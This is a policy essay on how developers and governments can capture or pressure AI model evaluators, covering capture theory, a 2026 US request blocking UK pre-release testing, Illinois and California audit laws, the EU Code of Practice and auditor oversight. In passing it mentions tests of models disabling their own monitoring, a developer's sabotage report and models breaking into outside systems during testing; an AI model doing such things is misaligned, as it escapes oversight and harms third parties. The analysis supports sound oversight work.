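An evaluator can come to serve the developer without being threatened. If it gradually learns to ask the questions the developer likes and skip the others, the developer has no reason to retaliate. Economists and political scientists call this capture when it happens to a regulator. Governments can also distort an evaluator's work, for reasons that may be unrelated to what developers want.

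### What a charge of capture has to prove

The theory goes back to George Stigler, an economist. His 1971 paper *The theory of economic regulation* argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. An industry could ask the state for cash, but new firms would arrive to share it, so established firms would rather have the state keep rivals out. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not allowed any new trunk airlines since it was created in 1938. Stigler also studied US states' weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

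Stigler thought that the purpose of a rule could be deduced from its effects. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that almost every rule benefits somebody, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. They define capture as a process that consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry, through the industry's own intent and action. To prove it, an accuser needs three things:

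1. an account of the public interest that critics could, in principle, show to be wrong;
2. a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. evidence that the industry deliberately acted to cause the shift, and that its actions plausibly explain a good part of it.

Evidence of intent is usually the hardest to get. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, that this supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that the commission would increasingly take the railways' view as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only that one lawyer with a stake in the matter predicted capture. They think the Civil Aeronautics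 Board comes closest to meeting their standard, but even there they find the evidence of the airlines' intent and action inconclusive.

Capture also comes in degrees. Under weak capture, the public is worse off than it should be but still better off than with no regulation, so it makes sense to repair the regulator. Under strong capture, the public would be better off abolishing or replacing it. Carpenter and Moss add a type that Stigler paid little attention to, corrosive capture, in which the industry gets weaker rules or laxer enforcement. This is the more likely danger for AI evaluators, because a developer has little need for an evaluator that keeps out rivals but gains a lot from easier tests and delays in reporting awkward findings.

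Imagine that a government institute drops a test of whether models can disable their own monitoring, after a developer complained about it.

| Explanation | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| Lobbying | Letters and meetings in which the developer argued against the test, whatever the institute then decided |
| Honest agreement | Written reasons that convince researchers with no ties to the developer |
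| Weakness | Too few staff or too little computing power, and the loss of other tests that developers had no quarrel with |
| Capture | Several useful tests dropped for poor reasons, and records of the developer working to get rid of them |

Lobbying can lead to regulatory capture, but even heavy lobbying does not always do so, because the developer may fail to persuade the regulator or may be right.

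Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket that one way to define the public interest is from the statutes a legislature has passed. Most AI evaluators work under contracts and voluntary agreements instead, so it is harder to say what public interest a captured evaluator is failing to serve. An evaluator can partly fix this by publishing what it intends to test and why. The demanding standard of proof is meant for accusations of capture, and someone deciding how far to trust an evaluator's report can reasonably become wary on much less evidence.

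### How capture would reach an evaluator

Evaluators depend on developers for both access and knowledge. A developer knows how it trained the model, which results surprised it and which tests its own staff consider silly. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes the same problem in lawmaking, where policymakers who recognise their own ignorance seek advice from dominant technology companies with a stake in the answer. METR withdrew some criticisms of Anthropic's sabotage report after hearing the company's private answers. An honest evaluator should do this if the answers are good, but an evaluator that believed whatever the company told it would have done the same, and outsiders could not have told the difference.

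Staff who move between evaluator and developer carry knowledge and loyalties with them. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from lawmaking in which Cédric O, a former senior French official, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. A developer that hires a government tester gets someone who knows which tests the government runs and how it scores them. But banning such moves would further limit the supply of expertise, which is already scarce.

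A shared outlook can have the same effect without any deal. Scholars call this cultural capture, in which officials absorb an industry's assumptions and vocabulary until they find it hard to see a problem any other way. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues observed that AI auditors speak at the same policy and standards events as the companies. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, a shared outlook counts as capture only if the companies set out to shape how evaluators think and the public is harmed as a result, but evaluators' reports would miss just as much if the influence were unintended.

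Developers also write many of the standards that evaluators apply. An evaluator that tests a model against a threshold in the developer's safety policy accepts the developer's choice of threshold, and developers can change these thresholds, as Anthropic did with several of its own in the first half of 2026. Some of the experts worried that voluntary policies such as Anthropic's would set the agenda for regulation. Others noted that companies can send more people than anyone else to the private bodies that write technical standards, and one suspected some companies of deliberately slowing those bodies down. Developers need to take part, since a standard written by people who have never trained a large model may be useless, but their influence is most dangerous when no other participant has the expertise to disagree with them.

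### Seventeen interviews on AI companies' influence

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. They showed each interviewee a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Two interviews were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and other researchers, and ten with people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of those in Europe. Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone who then worked for a company developing general-purpose AI.

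| Channel | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, such as which risks count | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence over academics, such as research funding | 10 |
| Managing information, such as withholding details of a model | 9 |
| The status of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Agenda-setting is the form of influence that affects evaluators most directly. One interviewee described how a company can treat the demographic variety of people in generated images as the main ethical measure, although it captures very little of the harm AI can do. An evaluator that adopted this measure could report its results honestly and still tell the public almost nothing about AI's harms. Another interviewee complained that companies prefer to argue over technical details, where they have more data than anyone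 else.

Most of the experts feared that industry influence would produce rules that were too weak, or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors. Most of the experts did not think AI companies had already captured American policy, and Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that they had.

The counts show how many interviews a channel came up in, not how much influence passes through it. Dinners are easier to notice than a slow change in what officials take for granted, and the experts may have mentioned some channels only because the table reminded them. Interviews with outsiders also can't establish that a company intended to move policy against the public interest, or that the policy would have been different without the company. The experts did not agree on what the public interest was. They named 14 goals for AI regulation, and only preventing harm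 came up in more than half of the interviews. The study gives good reasons to look for capture in particular places, but it does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof and was not meant to.

The interviews also took place before the American government had tested much. NIST formally set up the US AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of CAISI, in February 2024. A newer study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026) by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, uses news coverage of large global AI events instead of interviews. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, the researchers identified 27 patterns of corporate capture and compared them with the methods of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. Using news coverage avoids depending on the impressions of a few experts, but articles record only what journalists noticed and thought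 worth printing.

### When a government sets the terms

A government can influence an evaluator through its budget, leadership, remit and access to models. Some of this influence is legitimate, because voters elect ministers to set priorities and a public institute that ignored them would be unaccountable. The influence threatens the evaluator's credibility when officials use it to stop the evaluator from examining a subject or publishing a finding.

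In February 2025, Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. Cronicaweb's *Keir Starmer elige seguridad de inteligencia artificial sobre preocupaciones de seguridad ‘despierta’* presents this as part of an effort to move closer to the Trump administration. The government said it wanted the institute to concentrate on the most serious risks, which is a defensible use of a limited budget. But a minister had removed two subjects from the institute's work without dismissing anyone or altering any results, and readers of its later reports would have no way to tell that those subjects had been dropped.

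RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes a similar shift towards national security in the mandate of the American institute, CAISI. It adds that private evaluators have begun to shift the same way so that they can develop their methods alongside government institutes. Political priorities can therefore influence evaluators that the government does not direct.

### The block on British testing

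In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to the UK AI Security Institute until the American government had tested them. Politico broke the story, and a British official confirmed it, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request was not a legal order, but a company that refused risked displeasing the White House, according to Politico's reporting as cited in enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*.

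Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that a senior official said the government wanted to review the models and secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners. He also said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out", but Bloomberg described it as a change of policy. The British institute had also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that same month. That test is compatible with the official's claim if American agencies had finished reviewing Astra first.

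Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 is the only model the reports identify as missing from British tests. The company said the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access. Anthropic gave the institute no explanation, according to Bloomberg. The request probably accounts for the gap, but nobody has confirmed this. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit a model for the second time within a month.

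This was separate from a broader restriction in June, when the US Commerce Department barred foreigners, including foreign governments, from Anthropic's most advanced models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic cut off all its customers as a result. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile and argued that it undercut safety efforts worldwide.

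The stated reason for the September request has some merit. Models had broken into outside systems during testing, including an Australian government website. A country that learns of a new hacking tool first will want to fix its own weaknesses before more people can use the tool. That justifies a short head start. But the value of testing before release depends on how much time testers have. If a developer plans to release a model 30 days after finishing it and the American review takes 25, British testers get five days, about as long as SecureBio had with Astra.

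On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position. Trump's spokespeople did not immediately comment, according to the Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that the institute would keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the reversal to Narayan's lobbying, and he partly credited a recent summit with King Charles. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

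The public evidence doesn't suggest capture. No report claims that OpenAI or Anthropic asked for the block, and its stated purpose was to protect American systems. No one has shown that the British institute softened a finding to regain access. But the institute now knows it can lose access at a foreign government's request, which gives it a reason to avoid offending the US government as well as the developers.

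### Security agencies and CAISI

The September request fitted a wider shift of AI oversight towards American security agencies. Payne (2026) writes in *US weaponises AI IoT Cybersecurity Testing* that an executive order in June gave national security agencies oversight of American AI models, shortly before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models.

Intelligence agencies that review a model confidentially know things about foreign hackers and weapons programmes that no nonprofit could learn. Developers may show them material they would never allow in a published report, and the president can act on what they find. The public learns much less. If the agencies raise no objection to a model, they may have found nothing wrong, or found a problem that the developer then fixed. They may also have found a dangerous ability and accepted it, perhaps because the government wanted to use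 it, as could happen with a hacking ability that alarms safety evaluators but is useful to an intelligence agency.

This kind of review can therefore protect the country without giving anyone else a reason for confidence. The agencies could help, without revealing secrets, by publishing a short statement of what they tested and whether anything they withheld would change an outsider's view of the risk. METR already publishes such statements about redactions in developers' reports.

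In August 2024, CAISI's forerunner signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to models before and after public release. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, notes that the agreements were not legally binding. An institute that works on those terms is exposed to both regulatory capture and political pressure, because it needs the developers' goodwill to see their models and the administration's goodwill to keep its remit.

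CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which restricted Anthropic's models in June, while the company was on a Pentagon blacklist. If CAISI had published a harsh report on an Anthropic model that month, readers could not easily have told whether the model was unusually dangerous or the government disfavoured the company. Political pressure can lead evaluators to exaggerate a risk as well as hide one, and both make their findings less reliable for everyone who uses them.

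### Public and private evaluators

The British institute tests models because developers agree to it, and so far its size and reputation have got it more access than any legal power. A state could compel companies to give evaluators access, however, and supporters of public evaluators argue that only a state can. Public bodies also answer to legislatures. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that it had not received Mythos 5.1. A private evaluator under a confidentiality agreement might not have been free to disclose this.

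*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central government regulator. Developers could capture it, and so could professions that AI threatens, such as lawyers, teachers and doctors, who might want to slow down models that compete with them. All of these groups would also have only one regulator to target. Carpenter and Moss likewise accept that groups other than the regulated industry can capture a regulator.

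Private evaluators have no minister who can cut their budget or rewrite their remit, but they depend on developers, which can capture them in much the same ways. Several of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study doubted that current auditors were independent enough. Governments can also block private evaluators' access to models. The White House stopped a foreign state's institute from seeing a model by making a request to the developer, and it could do the same to a nonprofit in California. Philanthropic funding, such as METR's, would not prevent this because it cannot secure access.

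Since neither kind of evaluator is safe from both dangers, the better question is whether a combination would be harder to bend.

### Several evaluators, fixed terms and published methods

Suppose three evaluators have each found the same serious flaw in a model, and each has a 30% chance of keeping quiet to please whoever pays it. If those chances are independent, the probability that the public hears nothing is 2.7%. If there is also a 20% chance that someone silences all three at once, that probability rises to about 22%.

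Funding evaluators from different sources helps only to the extent that it removes pressures they share. A single funder would find it hard to influence all three evaluators if a levy funded one, philanthropy another and a foreign government the third. But each would still need the developer's permission to see the model. They might also share friends and beliefs, and so miss the same problem. Wei and colleagues' interviewees suggested few remedies for cultural capture beyond recruiting people from more varied backgrounds and warning officials about it.

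A British or Japanese institute has less reason than an American one to protect an American company or administration, and its results would be a useful check on CAISI's. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American, so a single government can cut off every foreign institute from their unreleased models. A country could make access a condition of selling AI services there, though developers might stay out of a small market. If two institutes tested a model jointly, at the same time, one government's review would at least not use up the other's testing time.

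Fixed terms for an institute's leaders would make it harder for a minister to remove someone over an unwelcome report. A single non-renewable term is safer than a renewable one, because a director hoping for reappointment has a reason to please the minister. But fixed terms do not guarantee independence. Members of the Civil Aeronautics Board served fixed six-year terms, and the board still kept out new trunk airlines for decades. A fixed term also would not have stopped Kyle from changing the British institute's remit.

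Published methods address that problem better. If an institute lists the risks it tests for, the thresholds it uses, and the date and reason for each change, outsiders can see when a subject disappears and ask who wanted it removed. The institute should still keep the test questions secret. Publication also helps against capture by developers, because researchers elsewhere can judge whether the reasons for a change are sound. Publication only works if someone has the time and expertise to read the list. Most of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study doubted that transparency alone would restrain industry, and Wei and colleagues put more weight on building technical skill in government and civil society, with independent funding.

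### Do strict rules protect large developers?

Critics of mandatory evaluation use the theory of capture to argue that strict rules might entrench the companies they were meant to restrain, because large developers can afford expensive tests and small rivals can't. Stigler predicted that every industry with enough political power would try to control the entry of new firms. The economist Sam Peltzman later gave examples from safety rules that may do good overall. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) explains that established drug companies bear the cost of proving a new medicine safe more easily than small innovators do, and that the banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller American banks to close.

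The burden on AI companies could be just as uneven. An evaluation at AAL-1, the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels, might cost around $450,000. That would add 0.045% to the cost of a $1 billion training run, but 22.5% to the cost of a $2 million one. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees suggested that a large company may also ask the government to turn its existing practices into law, so that it spends nothing extra while its competitors have to catch up.

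The usual reply is that a threshold can exempt small developers. If the rule applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, the same evaluation would never add more than 0.45% to that cost. Another interviewee thought that worries about barriers to entry made little sense for billion-dollar training runs, because the cost of computing already keeps out almost everyone. This reply is convincing for AAL-1, but the higher assurance levels require continuous monitoring and much tighter record-keeping, which might be a serious expense for a company that had only just crossed the threshold.

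Exemptions could let dangerous models avoid evaluation as development costs fall. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves every eight months. If that holds, a developer could match a $100 million model for about $12.5 million after two years. The developer would fall well under the threshold, but its model would be just as able to help someone make a weapon. Regulators could lower the threshold as costs fall, but would then cover smaller and smaller firms. A reasonable compromise would be to give models below the threshold a cheap screening test and fully evaluate only those that do alarmingly well.

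Politics does not always favour the biggest firms. Stigler's figures on American oil import quotas in 1959 show that the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, compared with 3.8% for the largest, because small firms had more influence in politics than in the market. People who warn about entrenchment may also have interests at stake. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some companies that accuse others of capture but would themselves benefit from weaker rules.

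Companies can lobby over the threshold itself. During the negotiations on the EU's AI Act, according to one of the experts, companies tried to raise the amount of computing power at which a model would count as advanced, and to widen the exemption for open-source models. An exemption meant for a start-up can end up covering a company worth billions if the people drafting it rely on that company to tell them where to set the limit.

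## What laws require and who oversees the evaluators

Nearly all the access evaluators had in 2026 came from contracts and public promises, which a developer can change or let lapse. A few governments have started to write outside evaluation into law. Illinois was the first American state to do so. In July 2026 it enacted a law requiring large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits don't start until 2028.

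### The rules in December 2026

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law since July 2026; audits from 2028 | Law since September 2026; criteria for verification bodies due by 2028, registry of auditors by 2029 | Open for signature since 2025 |
| Is outside evaluation required? | Yes, every year | No | Yes for signatories, with two exceptions |
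| Who chooses the evaluator? | The developer | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer |
| Who pays? | The developer may | The developer may | Left open |
| What access is guaranteed? | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit | None | Enough access and time to test the model properly |
| What becomes public? | A summary and a redacted report | Details of the auditors, but not their audit reports | A summary from the developer, where needed |
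| What follows refusal? | A fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million, in the Senate's version | Nothing | Possible fines under the EU's AI Act |

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. But neither New York nor California requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

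The White House Accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored its terms on independent evaluation would not break the law by doing so. But if the company had told customers it was following those terms, a state might sue it for misleading them, much as California has sued OpenAI over its public assurances about testing.

### What an Illinois auditor would check

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and earned more than $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. Each developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describes how it will test and protect its models. The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied with its duties, explains any material deviations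 and assesses the company's internal controls.

This mostly checks whether the developer followed its own rules. Suppose a framework counts a model as dangerous only if it can design a new pathogen entirely by itself. A model that could lead a novice through nine of the ten steps would fall below the threshold, and the auditor could truthfully report full compliance.

An ambitious auditor could also ask whether the developer's public reassurances about catastrophic risk were true, because the duties it checks include a ban on materially false or misleading statements about that risk. But the ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which would probably cover most judgements biased by the developer's interests. The framework must also cover models that the developer uses only internally, so the auditor can look at decisions made long before a release.

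The independence rules are minimal. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Unless a court read "financial interest" broadly, Arthur Andersen might have passed this test, because its problem was consulting income from Enron. The audit rules also don't stop a developer from changing auditors each year until it finds a lenient one.

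The auditor's formal right of access is broad and includes unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law. But the developer may require the auditor to work on site and may restrict copying and even note-taking. Without notes, an auditor would struggle to show later how it reached a conclusion, or to defend that conclusion against the developer's lawyers.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it with a summary. The developer makes the redactions, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe what kind of material it removed and why. The state attorney general, who enforces the law, also gets a redacted copy and so may not see the most important passages. When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report, it told readers whether the redactions affected its conclusions, but the law gives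 the auditor no explicit right to do this.

Anthropic proposed stronger terms on several of these points in June 2026, in a framework for federal regulation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes them at length. An evaluator would get access to the developer's documents and most capable models, and give its own view of the risks. It would publish its own review and say whether the redactions were appropriate and material. It could generally publish any information that was not confidential. The developer would still pick the evaluator. Four months later, Anthropic reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators it had not worked with before, which its proposal would not have allowed.

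The fines are small. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that passed the Senate caps the penalty for skipping an audit at $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, and only the attorney general can sue. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an AAL-2 examination, which would check whether a company followed its release procedure, would cost $1 million or more. A developer could save money by refusing its first audit and paying the fine. For a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold, the first fine equals about 17 hours of revenue. Bad publicity would probably deter a well-known company more than the fine would.

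Federal law could displace Illinois's audit mandate before anyone carries out an audit. Illinois accepts compliance with a federal rule in place of its own if that rule also requires independent audits on terms at least roughly as strict. The federal draft under negotiation in September 2026 would simply have overridden state AI laws.

### California regulates auditors first

California took the opposite order, writing rules for auditors before requiring anyone to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both laws on 9 September 2026. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* called SB 813 a first-in-the-nation framework for third-party assessments. The bill's final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that nobody has to engage a verification body or undergo an audit to develop or run an AI system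 in the state.

SB 813 instead lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate "independent verification organizations", auditors that have shown expertise in assessing AI risk. By January 2028 the agency must publish criteria for designation. It must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, taking into account conflicts of interest, misleading reports, poor records and cybersecurity lapses. A verification organization may charge the developer market rates if the fee doesn't depend on the result.

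An earlier draft would have created a seven-member commission to write safety standards. The final law instead requires the agency to convene working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know things the agency doesn't, but their employers will pay the auditors who must meet the criteria.

Developers have one reason to volunteer for an audit, which is that they could show it to the jury if someone sues over harm from an AI system. An audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. That would also give developers a motive to shop for a lenient audit.

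AB 1405 covers a wider group. From January 2029 nobody may sell or conduct an audit of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law without first joining a public registry. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) has stricter independence rules than Illinois does:

- An auditor can't take a job if any financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, though a reasonable fee doesn't count.
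- It can't examine its own work, such as a safeguard it designed for the company.
- Nobody who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit as an employee of the company in the past 12 months may work on it.
- Nobody on the audit may seek or accept a job with the company while the work is under way.

Earlier versions of the last rule barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after an audit, but the final version lets them apply for jobs there the day after they finish.

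AB 1405 also makes auditors report the limits of their work, including anything within scope that they didn't assess and any material gaps in their access. Evaluators already do something close to this voluntarily under AEF-1. But the report goes to the company, which doesn't have to publish it.

Being on the registry is weak evidence of an auditor's competence. To join, an auditor supplies its contact details, its certifications, a description of up to 500 words and an account of its procedures. The agency may investigate complaints and remove an auditor that broke the rules, after giving it a chance to fix the problem, but it has no duty to inspect anyone's work. Licensed accountants can mostly follow their own profession's standards instead, and the state accountancy board handles complaints against them. The agency estimated that the 2025 version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10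 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

Most of the evaluations described so far would probably fall outside the registry, because METR and SecureBio study what models can do and how dangerous they are, while AB 1405 covers compliance with state law. The Illinois audit, the only mandatory one in the country, also seems to fall outside the registry and California's stricter independence rules, since auditors are asked which California laws they work under when they register. Those rules may matter more later. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, sees the two laws as groundwork for audit requirements and expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit" (MLex, 2026).

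### Europe's Code of Practice

The European Code goes further than either state on testing the models themselves. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most advanced models, in addition to their own tests. They can skip this if the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk.

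The second exception is a sensible response to the shortage of evaluators, but developers could abuse it by offering terms that qualified evaluators would probably refuse, such as four days of testing and a requirement that the developer approve the report.

The Code treats 20 business days as adequate for most tests. Evaluators may need versions of the model with fewer safeguards or access to its internals. Signatories also promise not to store or analyse an evaluator's queries without permission, which addresses Bucknall and colleagues' worry about developers learning the test questions. The evaluator's report goes to the European AI Office along with the developer's own.

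Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine makers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and it can fine a developer that denies access. The Commission chooses the evaluator in these cases, whereas under the American laws the developer does.

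### How the PCAOB oversees auditors

An evaluator with a legal right of access can still do careless or dishonest work. Before 2002, the big American accounting firms mostly checked one another. Weeks after Enron went bankrupt, Deloitte published a review that found Arthur Andersen's quality controls sound.

Congress then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates financial markets. An accounting firm must register with the board before it can audit a company listed in the United States. The board's inspectors visit every year the firms with more than 100 such clients, and most others at least once every three years. They pick some audits, often risky ones, then read the files and question the staff.

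In 2023, inspectors found that in 46% of the audits they reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The figure fell to 39% in 2024. Inspectors tend to pick audits where they expect problems, so these percentages overstate the failure rate across all audits, but they suggest that a signed opinion from a registered firm is weaker evidence than most investors suppose.

The board can fine firms, ban individuals from auditing and revoke a firm's registration. In 2024 it fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million because hundreds of staff had cheated on internal training exams and the firm had misled investigators about it.

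There is some evidence that inspection improves audits. Some countries used to refuse entry to the board's inspectors, so the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux could compare foreign auditors that faced inspection with those that didn't. The auditors that faced inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its controls. Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial.

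Listed companies and brokers fund the board through a compulsory fee. The SEC approves the budget, which was about $400 million in 2025. Auditors and their clients therefore cannot punish the board by withholding money.

The board's own staff have been a weak point. Between about 2015 and 2017, KPMG hired people from the board and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. One of the leaks came from a board employee who hoped for a job at the firm. In 2019, KPMG paid $50 million to settle the SEC's case over the leaked lists and cheating on its training exams.

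The board is also vulnerable to politics. The SEC appoints its five members and approves its rules. In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled that the law protected the members too strongly against removal, and since then the SEC has been able to dismiss them at will. The SEC removed the board's chairman in 2021, after a change of administration. In 2025, after the next change, the SEC's new chairman asked the board's chair to resign. The House of Representatives voted that year to fold the board into the SEC, but the measure didn't survive in the Senate.

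### An auditor of AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues want a similar nonprofit for AI. Government would have final approval of its standards, and it could revoke an evaluator's accreditation. They hope a private body would keep up with the technology better than a government agency. They propose an accreditation programme with several tiers of certificate and endorsements for specialities. In the meantime, developers, philanthropists, investors and insurers would pay for public assessments of how good existing audits are.

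Even while the science is unsettled, inspectors could usefully check that an evaluator ran the tests it reported, disclosed its ties to the developer, and drew conclusions supported by its evidence. They could also compare drafts to see whether findings became milder after the developer commented. An inspector with access to METR's files could judge whether Anthropic's private answers justified dropping several criticisms.

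The inspector would then hold every developer's secrets through the evaluators' files, and would need at least as much security as the evaluators have. It would also have to recruit staff who understand frontier AI from the few organisations it inspects. This creates a risk seen in the KPMG leak, where inspectors hoped to work for the firm they inspected.

Revoking accreditation is a powerful threat in a large market, but it may be too damaging to use in a small one. In 2005 KPMG admitted to selling illegal tax shelters, and American prosecutors let it pay $456 million and avoid a criminal trial. Only four big accounting firms remained after Arthur Andersen's collapse, and prosecutors were widely thought to fear that an indictment would destroy KPMG and leave three. If only two evaluators can competently test whether a model helps with biological weapons, revoking one's accreditation might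 do more harm than its mistakes did.

Specialist endorsements partly solve this. An evaluator that botched a biology test could lose its endorsement for biology but keep testing for scheming. The body could also ban the individual responsible, or make a second evaluator check the first one's work for a year.

Funding the body is a smaller problem. The high end of California's estimate for its registry was $10 million a year. If the body cost the same and five developers split the cost equally through a compulsory fee like the PCAOB's, each would pay $2 million a year.

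Government approval would expose the standards to the political pressures already visible at CAISI. An administration that disliked a subject could decline to approve any standard for it, and evaluators might then stop testing for it. This would do less harm if evaluators didn't need accreditation to work, because unaccredited researchers could still publish and readers could decide how much the lack of accreditation mattered.

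### The danger of false assurance

The main argument against mandatory audits is that nobody yet knows how to do them well enough. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as premature for roughly this reason. According to Citizen Portal, the Chamber's representative told legislators that the field lacks objective standards for judging auditors, and that a registry without clear standards "will breed distrust". Trade associations have an interest in avoiding regulation, but Anka Reuel and other evaluation researchers raise similar concerns about the science of evaluation.

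Trusting evaluators too much would be worse than distrusting them. KPMG gave Silicon Valley Bank a clean audit opinion two weeks before the bank collapsed in March 2023. An audit opinion covers a company's accounts and doesn't guarantee that the company will survive, but many depositors probably didn't know this.

A weak audit can increase harm overall if it leads people to drop their precautions. Suppose 10 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and hospitals using them take precautions that prevent half the harm. Without an audit, the expected harm per model is the same as if 5% were dangerous and hospitals took no precautions. If an audit catches 3 of the 10 and keeps them off the market, 7 of the remaining 97 are dangerous, or about 7.2%. If hospitals then drop their precautions because the models passed, the expected harm per model rises from the equivalent of 5% to 7.2%. If they keep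 the precautions, it falls to 3.6%. With these numbers, an audit that leads hospitals to drop their precautions has to catch more than half of the dangerous models to reduce harm.

So a mandatory audit should end in a report of what the auditor examined, what it couldn't examine and how confident it is, not in a certificate of safety. Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels are meant to convey this information. The limitations section that AB 1405 requires would do the same if the public could read it.

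Brundage and colleagues list a related problem, keeping audits from turning into "a checkbox exercise", among the most urgent challenges. Rules that auditors can apply uniformly tend to be about paperwork, such as whether the company has a framework, ran the tests in it and had the right executive sign the form, so a developer can comply even if the tests are useless.

But checks on procedure are more useful than they sound. California alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies while it tested models, and Boeing's staff knew about a simulator result that never reached the FAA. An auditor could discover either failure by reading files and asking questions, even without a reliable way to measure how dangerous a model is. An Illinois audit seems fairly well suited to finding such failures, but it is a poor way to judge whether the company's thresholds make sense.

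The shortage of evaluators is a more practical objection. Illinois requires auditors to have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety. A large accounting firm could probably meet that requirement by taking on a few contractors, and it already knows how to examine internal controls. The first audits may therefore go to firms with little experience of AI risk and plenty of consulting work for technology companies. If METR and its peers did the audits instead, their researchers would have less time to study models because they would be checking things like whether a developer had published its framework on schedule.

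### What voluntary access is worth

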